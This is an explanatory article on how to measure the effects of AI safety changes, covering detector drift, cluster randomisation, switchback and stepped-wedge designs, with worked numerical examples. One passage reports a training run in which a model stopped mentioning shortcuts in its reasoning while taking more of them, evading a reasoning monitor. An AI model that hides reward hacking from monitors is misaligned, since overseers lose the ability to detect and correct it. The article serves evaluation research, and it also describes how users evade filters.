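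The 65–80% figure is about how often replies are bad, but users' welfare also depends on other things. The harm that bad replies do each week is roughly the number of distressed people who use the product, times the number of bad replies each of them gets, times the harm each bad reply does. The bad replies that remained may have been the most damaging ones. Some people may also have left, since users told OpenAI that the safer model felt colder and that they had lost a friend. The company's data doesn't cover whether those people found better help or a more flattering chatbot. An improvement this large makes it reasonable to expect that some users fared better, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

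### Changes that affect the detector

The correction for detector error assumes that the detector's sensitivity stays the same when the product changes. A safety change can alter that sensitivity, sometimes because the model or its users learn to avoid what the detector looks for.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a clear example from a small training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. During training, terms associated with shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

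In the same run, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions themselves. Anyone who judged the run by its notes would have seen a large improvement, even though the behaviour got worse.

If we treat those features as a rough count of the shortcuts, a monitor that catches every shortcut the model mentions would catch 89 of 100 at the start of training and miss 11. By the end, it would catch 80 of 126 and miss 46. The monitor's count would fall by 10% even though shortcuts rose by 26%. Correcting the final count with the original sensitivity would still show a fall, from 100 shortcuts to about 90, because the monitor's sensitivity would have dropped from 89% to 64%.

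Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reward could no longer depend on the notes. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that pressure on the notes caused the fall in the other. Google compared only two runs, and the one where mentions fell was small and not part of any production model. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over, though the mechanism hardly depends on them.

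People can adapt in the same way. Suppose the invented filter uses one classifier both to refuse requests and to count them. Users whose requests are refused try other wordings, and the ones that work are those the classifier doesn't recognise, so the count of harmful requests falls as users get better at evading the filter. A replay of last month's conversations wouldn't reveal this, because those users had no filter to evade. Similarly, if people learn that any mention of suicide brings up a hotline number, some may stop mentioning it, and a detector would then find fewer users at risk even though no one was safer.

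The makers need a measure that the filter does not act on. Google had one because it could inspect the solutions as well as the notes. For the filter, human reviewers could grade a random sample of conversations from both arms, including unflagged ones, without knowing which version each came from. If the harm is rare, the sample would have to be very large. A company can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from conversations that a second, unrelated classifier rates as suspicious, then weighting the results to represent all conversations.

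### Harm outside the chat or after the test

Some effects don't appear in the product's logs. For example, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and those people may never have used Grok themselves. The company also sees little of a user's life outside the chat, and researchers have only recently begun to run experiments on how chatbots affect it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) found few studies that estimate the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health, and points out that an earlier trial comparing text with voice had no group that went without a chatbot.

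In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Most participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so a company looking for emotional dependence in these chats would have found little.

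Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day without it. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often, and their working hours did not change detectably. Some said they asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for. But about half reported that their social lives changed little, got worse, or changed in mixed ways.

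Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the two-week group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, though neither effect had appeared when the abstinence ended.

The results are not secure, partly because many participants dropped out. About 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, and only 442 of the 625 remained by the follow-up. Dropout could account for the whole effect of 0.10 only if the extra people who left the one-day group had become less lonely by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, and Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 19% had used AI when they were supposed to abstain, which would usually make the measured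 effect too small.

Other evidence is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people, but shows only that one predicts the other. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The trial found no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness or relationships. This doesn't really conflict with the trial by Zhao and colleagues, because a trial with about 90 people per arm can reliably detect an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, four times what they found for loneliness. The number of people needed per arm is 2 × 7.85 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations.

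By the same formula, a company would need survey answers from about 1,570 people in each arm to detect an effect of 0.10, or somewhat fewer if it surveyed each person several times. That is easy for a company with a large product. But giving up AI is a much bigger change than switching to a new version of a chatbot. If a safety update had a tenth of that effect on loneliness, the company would need about 157,000 answers per arm.

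It would also measure only the local effect. The participants in the deactivation study gave up AI while their friends kept it, so their friends could still ask a chatbot instead of them. If everyone had stopped, people might have turned to one another much more, but they might also have found each other less available because everyone's tasks took longer.

User-level tests can miss harm that takes years to appear, however many users they include. *Optimising for Flourishing* raises the possibility that people who talk to others less will gradually lose the ability to connect with them, even if they don't feel lonely in the meantime. A user-level test can track this only while some users still have the old version. Most companies end the test after a few weeks and give everyone the winning version, so there is no longer a group to compare against.

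## Randomising groups of users

A user-level test can miss the global effect even when it measures the right harm, because people with the new version stay in contact with people who have the old one. Cluster randomisation reduces this problem by giving the same version to people who influence one another. The makers of the filter would sort users into groups so that most influence stays inside each group, then switch the filter on for everyone in randomly chosen groups. They would then compare the average outcomes of filtered and unfiltered groups, giving larger groups more weight if they want the effect per user.

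To see how much this helps, take a simple model that Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, apply to online marketplaces:

*Y*ᵢ = αᵢ + β*Z*ᵢ + γρᵢ + noise

Here *Z*ᵢ is 1 if user *i* has the new version and 0 if not, and ρᵢ is the share of the user's contacts who have it. Giving the user the new version changes the outcome by β, and giving it to all of the user's contacts changes the outcome by γ. The global effect is therefore β + γ.

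In an evenly split user-level test, about half of everyone's contacts have the new version, whichever version they have themselves. The γ term cancels out, and the test estimates only β. Now suppose the makers randomise groups, and a share *h* of each user's contacts are in the same group. A filtered user then has *h* + (1 − *h*)/2 of their contacts on the filter, and an unfiltered user has (1 − *h*)/2. These shares differ by *h*, so:

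estimate from groups = β + *h*γ

Suppose the filter directly prevents 5 harmful answers per 1,000 users, but once everyone has it, contacts pass on wordings that evade it, which adds back 2. The global effect is −5 + 2 = −3. A test that randomises individual users would estimate −5. Randomising groups that contain 40% of each user's contacts would give −4.2, and groups that contain 90% would give −3.2.

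Holtz and colleagues proved that grouping never increases the bias in models of this kind, even when β and γ have opposite signs. But the proof requires all the spillovers to act in the same direction. A filter may not meet that condition if some users pass on evasive wordings while others stop posting examples that others could copy.

### Which groups suit an AI product

| Group | Influence it mostly contains | Influence that crosses its borders |
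|---|---|---|
| One person's accounts | Retries from a second account | Contact with anyone else |
| Workspace | Prompts, answers and logins that colleagues share | Personal accounts, clients, friends |
| School | Answers and tips that classmates share | Accounts at home, friends elsewhere, social media |
| Region | Most contact within families, schools and workplaces | Online friends, people who disguise their location |
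| Language | Forums and public posts in that language | Bilingual users, translated prompts |
| Sharing community | Contact that appears in the product's own sharing logs | Answers pasted into other apps |

Workspaces are numerous and easy to identify, but they contain only business customers. A result from them might not hold for someone who talks to the chatbot alone at night.

Randomising by school is well suited to studying how young people use a product together. Felton suggests that cluster-randomised trials could be invaluable for studying widespread access to generative AI because they can capture changes in a whole social circle. But if pupils at schools given the unfiltered version can use the filtered one at home, or the reverse, the two groups will look too similar.

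Languages are the least promising groups in the table. There are few of them, and one language may account for a large share of all users, so the random assignment of that language could determine most of the result. Users can also ask a chatbot to translate an evasive prompt, which lets such prompts spread between language groups.

No way of grouping users prevents the groups from affecting each other through the company itself. If all groups' conversations go into one training set, or their reports go into one review queue, the company has to split that set or queue by group too.

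### Finding groups in a network

When no ready-made groups fit, a company can look for them in records of who interacts with whom. *Graph cluster randomization* sets out a method with five steps:

1. Draw a network with a line between any two users who are likely to affect each other, such as people who have shared answers.
2. Pick any user as a centre and mark everyone within two steps of that user. Pick another centre from the unmarked users, and continue until everyone has a mark.
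3. Put each user in the group of the nearest centre.
4. Toss a coin for each group to decide which version it gets.
5. Keep the users whose surroundings resemble a full launch or no launch at all, and weight each one by the inverse of the chance of ending up in that position.

The fifth step needs a rule for what counts as a close enough resemblance, called an exposure condition. Under full neighbourhood exposure, a user counts only if they and all their contacts have the same version. A fractional condition requires only that at least a set share of the user's contacts, say 90%, have the user's version. Core exposure is stricter because it also requires those contacts to have enough contacts with that version, and so on outwards.

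Suppose a user has ten contacts. In a user-level test, the user is fully exposed to the new version only if all 11 coin tosses assign it, which has a chance of 1 in 2,048. If everyone in the invented product had ten contacts, only about 4,900 of its 10 million users would be fully exposed, and each would carry a weight of 2,048. If groups are randomised instead, and each user and their ten contacts belong to three groups, the chance rises to 1 in 8, and about 1.25 million users are fully exposed.

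A looser condition includes more users. Suppose six of the user's ten contacts are in the user's own group, three are in a second group and one is in a third. The chance of full exposure is 1 in 8. If 90% exposure is enough, the third group no longer matters and the chance is 1 in 4. If 60% is enough, only the user's own group matters and the chance is 1 in 2. Each step makes the estimate less noisy but more reliant on users who still have contacts on the other version. If those contacts affect these users, the estimate is biased.

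The size of the groups involves a similar trade-off. *Graph cluster randomization* considers people in a ring who each affect only their two neighbours. Under full exposure, assigning people in blocks of three, the size of one person's neighbourhood, gives about 36% less variance than assigning them one by one. Larger blocks contain more whole neighbourhoods but leave fewer blocks to randomise, and with blocks of ten the variance is almost as high as with individual assignment.

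In general, the variance under individual assignment grows exponentially with the number of contacts. With the five-step method, it grows only in proportion to that number, provided the network does not expand too fast outwards from a user. A real social network may not meet this condition, and the records may omit much of the contact that matters.

*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook randomised groups of users on a network of about 2 billion users and 90 billion ties. The researchers measured the quality of a grouping by its purity, the share of ties that fall inside groups. A single group of all users would have a purity of 100% but would leave no other group to compare it with. At Facebook, groups of very unequal size had much higher purity than equal-sized groups, and experiments using either kind could detect effects of about the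 same size.

One of Facebook's tests changed how people reply to "stories", short posts by other users. The new design hid most emojis behind a button, and people who had it sent about 24% fewer emoji replies. Since someone receives every reply, a full launch would probably cut replies received by a similar percentage. The user-level test detected no fall in emoji replies received, because people in both arms got replies from viewers with both designs. In the group-level test, where only about 40% of the ties were inside groups, emoji replies received fell by 6.4%. This is closer to the expected fall, but only about a quarter of it.

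*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes LinkedIn's method for cases like this, where a change to one set of people affects another. The method builds each group around a central person, such as someone who posts updates, and adds the viewers who interact with that person most. The viewers get one version or the other, and LinkedIn measures the effect on the central people. It measures leakage by the loss rate, which is the share of a central person's interactions that come from viewers in the other arm.

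Simply discarding the central people with the highest loss rates removed about 85% of all central people but lowered the overall loss rate only from 30.0% to 28.7%, because the viewers of the discarded people still interacted with those who remained. Su and Yan instead remove the worst cases a few at a time and reassign their viewers after each round, which brings the loss rate below 10%. If the loss rate is *L*, central people in the two arms differ by 1 − 2*L* in the share of their interactions that come from viewers with the new version. Under the simple model above, lowering the loss rate from 30% to 10% would raise the share of the spillover that a test captures from 40% to 80%.

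X could adapt this method to test a filter on Grok's images, where a user-level test that counted victims would show no effect. It could build groups around people whose photographs appear on the site, assign versions to the accounts that usually interact with them, and count the images of each person. This would work for people whose harassers are regular contacts, but not for those harassed by strangers or anyone who isn't on X.

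Groups go out of date as people make new contacts, but Facebook has to stop all the tests that use a set of groups before it can refresh that set. Su and Yan check their groups again after 14 days. Some people also have too many contacts to fit into any group. LinkedIn leaves out the best-connected 0.1% of central people for this reason, then reweights its results to represent everyone. An AI company that did the same with its sharing network might exclude the people who spread evasive prompts most widely, and reweighting cannot show how people outside the test would have behaved.

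### One fee change, tested in two ways

A company can find out how much grouping matters by testing the same change with and without it at the same time. Holtz and colleagues did this at Airbnb, where hosts list homes and compete for guests. From 16 to 21 March 2019, longstanding listings had higher guest fees than usual in the treatment arm and lower fees than usual in the control arm. Newer listings kept their usual fees.

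The researchers first grouped homes that people tended to view in the same search session, since those were likely to compete. They then randomly chose a quarter of the groups for listing-level randomisation, in which each home was randomly assigned its fees separately. They randomised the other three-quarters by group, so all the homes in a group got the same fees. The test covered 2,602,782 listings, and the group-randomised part had 5,960 groups.

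| Method | Listings | Effect on bookings per listing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each listing randomised | 647,377 | −0.345 | 0.013 |
| Whole groups randomised | 1,955,405 | −0.277 | 0.012 |

Both methods found that higher fees reduced bookings, but the listing-level test made the loss look larger, probably because guests who saw a mixture of fees chose the cheaper homes. This moved bookings from the higher-fee arm to the lower-fee arm. If every home had the higher fee, guests would have fewer cheap alternatives. Blocked users who retry on unfiltered accounts would distort a test of the filter in the same way.

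Holtz and colleagues estimate that interference accounted for 19.8% of the listing-level result, give or take 9.1 percentage points. They treat this as a minimum, because guests also compare homes in different groups. The estimate was 26% where the groups matched people's searches better and 15% elsewhere, but that difference could be due to chance. The 2020 draft of the study, which used a larger sample of listings, put the overall figure at 33%, so the exact share is less certain than the direction.

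The group-randomised part was more accurate, but it needed three times as many listings to reach about the same standard error. Even a very large test may not detect a smaller effect. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, a 2020 draft by Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, also describes a test of a new algorithm that suggested higher prices to hosts, many of whom ignored such suggestions. By the point estimate, interference accounted for 54% of the listing-level effect, but even with more than 4.5 million listings the researchers couldn't distinguish that from zero. The effect of a safety filter that few users encounter would be hard to measure for the same reason.

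Facebook found a larger gap when it tested a change that promoted job adverts with no applicants. Applications to these jobs rose by 71.8% in its user-level test, but by 49.7% when it randomised whole commuting zones, which are areas where people live and work. In the user-level test, once someone with the new version applied for a job, that job no longer counted as having no applicants when a control user applied. This lowered the control arm's total and exaggerated the benefit. The zone-level estimate was less precise (±17.8 percentage points, compared with ±5.1), but the two estimates still differed by a statistically significant amount.

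Karrer and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the method, and they expect many product changes to need no grouping. When interference is weak, randomising groups can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias.

### Varying the share of users in each group

Giving the filter to everyone in a group or to no one in it lets researchers estimate the global effect, but doesn't show how much of that effect comes from users' own versions of the product and how much from other people's. A two-stage design, like the one in the French job-counselling trial, can separate the two. Researchers first randomise the share of each group that gets the filter, then randomise which users in the group get it.

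Suppose the makers give the filter to no users in a third of the regions, half the users in another third, and all users in the rest. The table uses invented numbers to show how many harmful requests succeed each week per 100,000 users.

| Share of region with the filter | Filtered users | Unfiltered users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 30 | 130 | 80 |
| All | 40 | – | 40 |

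In the half-covered regions, filtered users have 100 fewer successes than unfiltered users, which is the direct effect at that coverage. But unfiltered users there have 30 more successes than people in regions without the filter, probably because blocked users borrow their accounts. Filtered users have 10 more successes in fully covered regions than in half-covered ones, perhaps because evasive wordings spread faster when everyone needs them. Subtracting both spillovers from the direct effect gives a global reduction of 100 − 30 − 10 = 60.

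A user-level test would have produced only the numbers in the middle row, which imply a cut of 77%, when the true cut is 60%. The two spillovers also need different remedies, since the makers could reduce account-sharing with better login checks but would have to retrain the classifier to catch new wordings.

These comparisons are valid only if regions don't affect one another, and each uses only some of the regions, so the estimates are noisier than in an all-or-nothing test. The design is also harder to run. Shekhar and Howard's method for choosing between designs scores operational burden from 0 to 1. They give ordinary user-level randomisation 0.10, group randomisation 0.35 to 0.45, and designs that vary the treated share 0.70 to 0.90. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

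Facebook's standard design, a simpler alternative, randomises some groups as a whole and randomises users individually in the others. The company can then compare users who have the new version across the two kinds of group. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the versions other people have must affect a user's outcomes.

### When there are only a few groups

Chance differences between groups mostly average out when there are thousands of workspaces, but they may not with six regions, where a coin toss for each could put the three largest in the same arm. Stratification prevents this by sorting similar groups into sets and randomising within each set. Holtz and colleagues sorted their groups of listings into sets of up to eight with similar past bookings and spending, though in the 2025 study they used the sets only to adjust the analysis.

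Matching is stratification with two regions in each stratum. The makers could pair regions that had similar rates of bad answers before the test and toss a coin to decide which region in each pair gets the filter. If *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of paired regions, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − *r*. With a correlation of 0.75, the standard error halves. For the 40 regions in the earlier example, it would fall from 0.22 percentage points to 0.11, the same reduction as from using four times as many regions.

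After the test, analysts can also adjust for each region's past results. This reduced standard errors by more than 30% in some of Facebook's tests on commuting zones.

The usual formulas for confidence intervals can be unreliable with so few groups. A randomisation test avoids them by using the random assignment of groups instead. Suppose the makers give the filter to three of six regions, chosen at random. Harmful replies per 10,000 users then change by −9, −7 and −4 in the filtered regions, and by −5, −1 and +2 in the others. The average change is −6.7 with the filter and −1.3 without it, a gap of 5.3.

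If the filter had no effect on anyone, each region would have had the same result whichever version it got. The makers can therefore work out the gap for every assignment they could have drawn. There are 20 ways to choose three regions out of six:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

Only one other choice, which swaps the filtered region at −4 for the unfiltered region at −5, gives a gap at least as large. Counting the actual assignment, 2 of the 20 assignments give a result at least this favourable, so the one-sided *p*-value is 0.10.

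If the filtered regions had the three best results, the *p*-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. This is the smallest possible value, however large the effect and however many users each region contains. If the makers also wanted to detect harm from the filter, they would need a two-sided test, for which the smallest possible *p*-value would be 0.10.

| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided *p*-value |
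|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 groups | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 matched pairs | 8 | 0.125 |
| 4 of 8 groups | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 matched pairs | 32 | 0.031 |
| 20 matched pairs | 1,048,576 | about 0.000001 |

Matching regions makes estimates more precise but rules out some assignments, and the test can count only the assignments that the design allowed. With six regions, matching leaves too few assignments to get a *p*-value as low as 0.05, but with 40 regions this limit no longer matters.

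The test remains valid even if regions affect one another, because a filter with no effect on anyone has no spillovers either. But a small *p*-value shows only that the filter had some effect. The estimated size of that effect may still be wrong if regions affect one another.

### Misusers who can appear to be anywhere

Randomising by region works best when users stay in their own region. In a test of whether a new version gives better replies to people in distress, few users will disguise their location to get the old one. But someone who wants an answer that the new version blocks has a reason to do so, and can easily use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere.

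Suppose again that users make 10,000 harmful attempts a week, half of them in filtered regions. The filter blocks 4,000 of those 5,000 attempts, and users retry 2,000 of them on other accounts. If they use friends' accounts, and 90% of those friends live in the same region, only 200 retries reach an unfiltered region and succeed. The unfiltered regions then have 5,200 successes and the filtered regions have 1,000. Doubling the difference suggests that a full launch would prevent 8,400 successes a week, close to the true figure of 8,000.

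If the same people use VPNs, they can switch regions until they find one without the filter. All 2,000 retries then succeed there, and the estimate from the test is that a full launch would prevent 12,000 successes. This is the same impossible figure as in the user-level test, but it comes from 40 units instead of 10 million.

The makers could assign each account permanently to the region where its owner registered, so that using a VPN later would not change its version. They could also group accounts that share a phone number, payment card or device. Karrer and colleagues give one person's accounts across several services as an example of a meaningful group. Both measures would stop casual retries but would do little against the reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once, since such a network can register accounts wherever it likes and hide what connects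 them. As long as some accounts lack the filter, the network's customers can buy access to one.

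## Randomising when the whole product changes

The makers can prevent misusers from seeking out unfiltered accounts by giving everyone the same version at any given moment and randomising by time period instead of by account. In a switchback experiment, they divide the calendar into periods and toss a coin for each one to decide whether the whole product runs with or without the filter. The simplest estimate of the filter's effect is the average outcome in filtered periods minus the average in unfiltered ones.

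Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the switchback design to studies from the 1930s and 1940s that alternated the diets of dairy cows and measured their milk. The design's main weakness is carryover from one version to the next. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) credits the statistician William Cochran with the first formal discussion of carryover, in 1939.

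### Twelve weeks with one week of carryover

Suppose that without the filter, 100 harmful requests per 100,000 users succeed each week. The filter stops 70 of them, but 10 of those succeed a week later, either in new wording or because the filter is off by then. If the filter were always on, there would be 100 − 70 + 10 = 40 successes a week, so the global effect is −60.

The makers toss a coin for each of six two-week blocks and get the following results:

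| Weeks | Filter | Successes in the first week | Successes in the second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Off | 100 | 100 |
| 3–4 | On | 30 | 40 |
| 5–6 | On | 40 | 40 |
| 7–8 | Off | 110 | 100 |
| 9–10 | On | 30 | 40 |
| 11–12 | Off | 110 | 100 |

The filtered weeks average 36.7 successes and the unfiltered weeks 103.3, so the naive estimate is −66.7. This exaggerates the benefit because the filter delayed some successes until unfiltered weeks instead of preventing them. Dropping the first week after each switch (weeks 3, 7, 9 and 11) leaves averages of 40 and 100, which gives the correct answer of −60.

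This correction drops four weeks, a third of the data. If weekly counts also varied by about 10 for unrelated reasons, the standard error would rise from 5.8 to 7.1. The correction would still be worthwhile, because the naive estimate also has a bias of 6.7, which brings its typical total error to 8.8.

Carryover can also hide a benefit. Hu and Wager describe a ride-hailing company that compares sending the nearest driver with a forward-looking rule that keeps drivers where they will soon be needed. Just after a switch, each rule inherits the driver positions left by the other, so the nearest-driver rule starts with well-placed drivers and the forward-looking rule starts with badly placed ones. The naive comparison could therefore severely underestimate the benefit of the forward-looking rule.

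As Hu and Wager explain, Iavor Bojinov, David Simchi-Levi and Jinglong Zhao assumed in 2023 that carryover ends after a known number of periods, *m*. If a period and the *m* before it all had the same version, the result for that period is then the same as if the version had been permanent. Their estimator keeps only such periods and weights each one by the inverse of its chance of being kept. In the example, *m* is 1. Keeping week 4 required one coin to land on "filter" and keeping week 5 required two, so week 5 counts twice as much as week 4. The weights don't change the averages here, but they would if some weeks were naturally busier than others.

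Hu and Wager assume that carryover fades by at least a fixed proportion in each period, though it may never end completely. After *b* periods, at most e^(−*b*/*t*) of it remains, where *t* is called the mixing time. The makers would discard a stretch of data after every switch, called a burn-in, that is long enough for the remaining carryover to be negligible. After a week, up to 3% remains if the mixing time is two days, and up to 79% if it is 30 days.

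### How long each period should last

If the makers of the filter had alternated the versions every week, each filtered week would have had 30 successes and each unfiltered week 110. The naive estimate would have been −80, and dropping the first week after each switch would have left no data. With randomly assigned blocks of *L* weeks, the naive estimate is too large by 10/*L* on average, because carryover affects only the first week of each block. Longer blocks reduce this bias but allow fewer coin tosses.

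The same trade-off limits any switchback that simply compares averages. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*L*, while the chance error grows in proportion to √(*L*/*T*) for an experiment of *T* periods. The two balance when *L* is proportional to the cube root of *T*. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/∛*T*, so halving it takes an experiment eight times as long. Hu and Wager prove that a suitable burn-in brings the rate close to 1/√*T*, so that halving the error takes slightly more than four times as long.

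*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong, 2024) lists three sources of error besides carryover: regular cycles in the outcome, similarity between neighbouring periods, and other experiments running at the same time. Assigning whole weeks to each version gives both the same mix of weekdays, but the filter could still be on mostly during school holidays.

Analysts can sometimes correct for a bad choice of period after the experiment. The estimator in *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (Johari, Peng and Xing, 2026) credits each assignment with the outcome in its own period plus the outcomes in the next *k* periods. In the filter example, turning the filter on lowers successes by 70 in the same week and raises them by 10 in the next. If the makers tossed a coin every week and used *k* = 1, the estimator would average −70 + 10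 = −60 without discarding any weeks.

Johari and colleagues allow background conditions to change arbitrarily over time, and the analyst needs only the assignments and outcomes. Like Hu and Wager, they assume that the influence of past assignments fades geometrically. They also use an approximation that works best when the two versions change the system's behaviour only slightly.

In one set of simulations, the naive estimate had an average error of 48.7% of the true effect. Looking one period ahead reduced the error to 27.1%, and looking three ahead reduced it to 23.2%. Looking ten ahead raised it to 47.3%, because each extra period adds noise. In a simulation of New York taxis, the naive estimates were badly biased with periods of 10 to 30 minutes, but 60-minute periods worked well. The new estimator reduced the bias across these period lengths.

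Confidence intervals can still be unreliable if *k* is too small. In a simulated hospital emergency department, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94.6% of the time with *k* = 5 but only 2% with *k* = 2. Johari and colleagues suggest increasing *k* until the estimate changes little relative to its standard error.

### Six coin tosses

Longer periods reduce the number of independent assignments in a switchback, which has only one per coin toss. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a higher fare on 20,000 ride requests in blocks of 1,000, and so has only 20 independent assignments. The 12-week test of the filter has six independent assignments.

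Liu and Zhong devised a randomisation test that remains valid with so few blocks. It tests the hypothesis that the outcome in every period would be the same whether the product always had the filter or never had it. If that is true, a week that follows a week with the same version would have the same count under either permanent version. But the hypothesis doesn't determine the count in the first week after a switch. The makers therefore have to drop the first week of every block, even week 5, because different coin tosses could have put a switch just before it.

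This leaves one week from each block, with counts of 100, 40, 40, 100, 40 and 100. Six coins can land in 64 ways, and only the actual sequence puts all the low counts in filtered weeks and all the high ones in unfiltered weeks. The one-sided *p*-value is therefore 1/64, or 0.016.

The test assumes that carryover lasts no longer than *m* periods. The makers can check this, as Liu and Zhong propose, by seeing whether the version in one block predicts outcomes in the next block after its first *m* periods. If it does, carryover lasts longer than *m*, but if it doesn't, the data may be too sparse to show longer carryover. Liu and Zhong therefore advise choosing *m* from prior knowledge, because their results don't justify using the same outcomes both to choose *m* and to test the effect.

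### Filters and people who wait

A company can turn a filter on or off within minutes, so it could toss a coin every hour to decide whether the filter is on, which would give 168 assignments a week. That would be a good way to measure how often the filter refuses harmless requests, because someone who asks about cleaning products and gets a refusal is unlikely to try again an hour later.

But someone who wants a harmful answer may well try again later. Suppose again that users make 10,000 harmful attempts a week and the filter blocks 80% of them, but the makers alternate the two versions weekly. If users repeat half of the blocked attempts in the following unfiltered week, that week has 10,000 + 4,000 = 14,000 successes, while a filtered week has 2,000. From the difference, the makers would estimate that the filter prevents 12,000 successes a week, the same impossible figure as in the user-level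 test.

Deciding by coin toss whether the filter is on in each period hides the schedule from users, but a refused user can get around the filter without knowing the schedule, by running a script that repeats the request every few minutes until it succeeds. The makers could discard the data from the start of each unfiltered period, when these postponed requests arrive, but the periods would have to be long enough for the backlog to clear.

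Users who learn the schedule cause a different problem, called anticipation, in which a future version affects behaviour now. If people know that the filter will return on Monday, they may make their harmful requests on Sunday. Discarding the data from just after each switch doesn't remove that surge, because it happens before the switch. Liu and Zhong's second check tests for anticipation by checking whether outcomes just before a change are related to the version that comes next. The makers can reduce the risk by tossing each coin at the last moment and telling nobody the result.

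### Switching region by region

The makers could get more assignments by tossing a separate coin for each of their 40 regions every week, which would give 2,080 a year instead of 52. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) proposes redrawing each period's assignment so that the two groups of regions have similar earlier results. The method handles carryover that lasts one period by first sorting regions by the version they had in the previous period, then randomising within each set. Analysts can then compare regions that stayed on the filter with similar regions that stayed off it.

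That method does not account for spillovers between regions, which switching by region reintroduces. On a given day, some regions have the filter and others don't, so someone who wants to misuse the product can again use a VPN to reach an unfiltered one.

In *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025), Jia, Frazier and colleagues allow for spillovers between people whose contacts change over time. At the start of each block of time, the experimenter groups people by their current contacts and tosses a coin to choose each group's version. The estimator uses a person's outcome only if that person and all their recent contacts had the same version for long enough. Jia and colleagues assume that carryover fades quickly and that the versions don't influence who is in contact with whom.

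In return, their upper bound on the mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of people times the number of periods. However, the bound also grows with the number of people who share a group with each person or their contacts. If the highest such number is five, the bound contains a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. That is a worst case, but the number tends to rise when contacts change quickly. The assumption about contacts is also doubtful for a filter, because a blocked user has a reason to seek out new people who can help.

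### Fine-tunes and age limits

A company can switch a fine-tune as easily as a filter, by sending requests to a different set of weights, but the fine-tune's effects on people can last much longer. Someone who has learned to trust the chatbot with personal problems won't lose that trust on the day the model changes. A saved conversation also contains the old version's replies, which the new version receives as input.

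The makers could exclude conversations that span a switch, but users would still carry over habits from the earlier version. If that version's influence on a user's trust had a mixing time of 30 days, the makers would have to discard the first 90 days of data after every switch (the burn-in) to reduce the influence to 5%. With a few switches a year, they would discard nearly all their data. Some effects may not fade at all, such as the end of a friendship while a flattering model was encouraging a user's resentment. Hu and Wager's method explicitly excludes effects that accumulate or persist.

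A switchback can therefore measure the immediate effects of a fine-tune, such as whether it improves replies to people in distress in new conversations. It can't measure how a year of using the new model affects them. The estimate also applies only to the dates of the test. Hu and Wager note that an experiment in December estimates the effect for that December, with its holidays and weather, and that applying the result to July requires further assumptions.

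A company can't sensibly test an age limit by switching it on and off. If it excluded 15-year-olds in some weeks and readmitted them in others, it would be testing a rule that nobody intends to adopt. Teenagers who moved to a competitor might not return when the limit was lifted, and adults who had proved their age would not need to do so again.

### Rollouts in a random order

If a change has to stay in force once it starts, the makers can randomise its starting date in each region. In a stepped-wedge trial, every region begins with the old version and switches to the new one at a different time, in a random order. Between the first switch and the last, the makers can compare regions that have the new version with regions still waiting for it.

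Suppose an age limit starts in region A in month 2, in region B in month 3 and in region C in month 4. The outcome is the monthly number of calls about chatbots to a children's helpline per million residents. Without the limit, calls would rise by 10 a month in every region, from 100 in month 1 to 130 in month 4. The limit prevents 10 calls in its first month, 20 in its second and 30 in its third, as teenagers gradually lose the habit of using the product.

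| Region | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (limit from month 2) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B (limit from month 3) | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| C (limit from month 4) | 100 | 110 | 120 | 120 |

The six monthly figures with the limit and the six without it both average 106.7. Comparing these averages hides the limit's effect, because the months with the limit came later, when there would have been more calls anyway. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, report that a significant number of published trials had major flaws, including a failure to adjust for such trends.

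The usual regression does adjust for them. It gives each region its own level, gives each month its own level, and adds a single number, β, wherever the limit is in force. Here it estimates β at −5, which is smaller than the effect in any month. The regression assumes that the limit reaches its full effect at once and stays there. It therefore treats region A's flat line as evidence about the background trend, although the line is flat only because the limit's growing effect cancels out the rise in calls. With this schedule, the estimate works out as:

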